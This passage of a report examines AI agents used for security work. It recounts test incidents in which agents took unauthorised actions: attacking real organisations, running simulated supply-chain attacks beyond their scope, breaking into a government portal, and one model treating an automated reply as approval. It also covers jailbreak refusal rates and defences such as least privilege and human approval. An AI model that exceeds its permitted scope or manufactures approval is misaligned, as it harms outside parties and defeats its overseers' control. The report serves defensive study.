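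Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to the risk from a security agent that needs internet access, because Anthropic does not report how many of the reviewed runs had an open connection. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, yet neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

AISI had a similar incident that month, in a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The programmer Simon Willison finds the result unsurprising because AISI had also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. His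 explanation is convincing, but some real deployments may resemble the test, since a company's security agent may need internet access and vetted customers can get versions with fewer restrictions.

In September 2026, AISI reported a test that was entirely simulated. It gave agents a security task and recorded whether they attacked the suppliers of software outside the permitted scope. The filters were again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

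| Model | Runs with a completed attack outside the scope |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (before release) | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness. However, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in several kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models. The main limitation is that a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. AISI considers it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

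OpenAI, by contrast, describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims can be true because a model can behave better across a developer's broad set of tests and worse in a situation that AISI designed drawing on earlier incidents. AISI's test is more relevant to a company that wants to use the model as a security agent, because it involves a security task with a defined scope.

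After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. More cases have since become known. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health insurance statistics and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security counts this among the incidents that occurred during tests of AI systems. Such test incidents do not show how often security products deployed in companies exceed their scope.

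### Least privilege and human approval

One of the 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package was a security company's scanner, which automatically installed new software packages and checked them for malware. The package's hidden code copied credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems. The principle of least privilege is to give every program only the access it needs for its task, so a scanner that has to run hostile code should hold no credentials that work anywhere else.

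For agents, instructions are a weaker limit than technical barriers. Anthropic believes that its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI's test suggests that clear instructions help but are not enough. GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets even after AISI rewrote the instructions to restrict the task to listed local systems. A network barrier works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Advice in IT Brief UK is to block internet access by default, grant it only when a task requires it, and monitor agents as they work so that someone can stop them.

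These barriers can fail too. Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake, and OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. AISI expects that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. Least privilege is therefore also useful as a second line of defence, because an agent that escapes with few credentials can do less harm.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The software should therefore block high-risk commands until an identified person approves them, rather than rely on the model to ask for permission in a chat.

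A person who has to approve hundreds of routine commands a day may also stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that reach outside the network. The person needs to see the actual command and its target, because an attacker may have influenced the model's explanation, as in the log experiments with injected remediation advice. Human checks sometimes work. According to a practitioner in IT Brief UK, the attack in AISI's July incident failed because a person noticed the malicious code and rejected it.

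### Restricted access and refusals

AI developers try to prevent misuse by training public versions of their models to refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around these restrictions, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times against Astra would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also monitors users across several conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

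The refusal rate does not measure how many legitimate requests the model turns down. Defenders may legitimately ask how an attack works, for example to check whether a repair has closed the flaw. If 1% of 10,000 security requests are malicious, and the model refuses 91.5% of these and 5% of the legitimate ones, it would turn down about 92 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones. ESET's discovery showed that attackers have also started to exploit refusals by planting forbidden requests in malware.

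Staged access is meant to reduce this drawback. The developer gives vetted defenders a less restricted version first and keeps stricter limits for everyone else. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that wider access to security functions requires additional checks. Large security companies can presumably pass such checks more easily than small hospitals or volunteers who maintain free software, who also have systems to protect. Vetting customers also does not prevent the model from exceeding its scope.

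Staged access gives defenders only a temporary advantage. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions, and the developer cannot withdraw it. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, restricting a new closed model gives defenders perhaps half a year to find and repair flaws before attackers can use an equally capable model without restrictions.

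### Publishing attack research

Security researchers commonly report a software flaw privately and publish the details after the maker fixes it. Irregular follows this practice and describes only in general terms the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, since some may remain in systems in use. Anthropic said it would release one lightly redacted transcript of its incidents but withhold the others for now to protect the organisations affected.

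Waiting for a repair before publishing a weakness is harder with detectors than with other software. A software maker can usually repair a single flaw with an update, but a detector may still misjudge many altered files after retraining. If researchers waited for a complete repair, they might never publish. Withholding findings can also harm defenders. If *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had not been published, organisations might have kept relying on the defences that it circumvented.

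Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing the conditions, measurements and countermeasures but not a program that turns malware into a version that evades detection. Joyce and colleagues made a similar compromise when they released the features and labels of EMBER2024 without the original files. However, others then cannot check every claim. For instance, a defender who receives only altered feature values cannot test whether the corresponding malware would still run.

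Kanchi and colleagues' decision to publish everything seems justified by this standard. Their code helps defenders who have little data, and an attacker would still have to obtain labelled records, build a surrogate model and produce a working file. Releasing a tool that produces the working file would be much harder to justify.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Defenders have several advantages. They can give a model their source code, network plans and credentials, which an attacker has to discover. They can search for flaws before a product goes on sale, and one repair can protect every customer. A successful run in AISI's test cost a median of $168, so even a medium-sized company could afford to search its network regularly. Attackers also have to avoid detection, a difficulty the Zero Energy test left out.

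An attacker needs only one way in. If a network has 20 exploitable flaws and the defender's model has a 95% chance of finding each one independently, it will miss at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Attackers also do not have to avoid blocking legitimate customers or wait for permission to act. A company may need weeks to test and install a patch, and some old equipment cannot be patched.

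The calculation overstates the attacker's advantage if both sides use the same model, because the attacker's search will tend to miss the same flaws as the defender's. The outcome then depends more on who searches first and how quickly the defender fixes the flaws it finds. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems they cannot maintain, though it acknowledges that none of its advice is new.

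These arguments suggest that well-staffed organisations with modern systems could gain more from the models than their attackers do, while organisations with old systems and few staff could lose out. There is little evidence for either claim. AISI's network tests measure how well models attack, but not how many flaws a real organisation finds and repairs with them. Reports of real attacks are also hard to interpret. Engadget attributes a days-long outage of some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to an "AI-powered hack", but does not explain how much AI contributed.

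### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and the instructions for use must state their accuracy (summarised in the European Commission's *Article 15*). Systems should withstand errors and faults, and their developers must also address attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of error from natural ones, such as a change in the data a system receives.

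The provision on attacks lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks. But the duty applies only "where appropriate", and the provision sets no minimum detection rate or maximum attack success rate. A developer probably could not ignore poisoning altogether, but the article does not specify whether a filter that catches 10% of well-hidden poison is enough.

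These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

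Most security detectors will probably remain outside the high-risk category even then. AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, and the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, state that components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify". The Commission takes the same position in its draft guidelines, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Act may therefore require a model that monitors a plant's water pressure to withstand poisoning and evasion, but not the detector that protects the plant's network.

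The exemption leaves some uncertainty about tools that can act. Under the amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, components whose failure endangers people's health or safety also count as safety components. A tool that wrongly disconnected a hospital's equipment could have that effect, although the recital suggests it would still be exempt if its only purpose were cybersecurity. A product that combines security with other functions has a weaker claim to the exemption.

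Other parts of the Act may also cover security tools, such as the separate rules for AI at work if a tool evaluates employees' behaviour. For wireless devices, Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treats some AI cybersecurity components as high-risk. That document predates the Omnibus, which tied the idea of a safety function more closely to the provider's intended purpose (EUR-Lex), so manufacturers cannot yet assume that these components will count as high-risk or that they won't.
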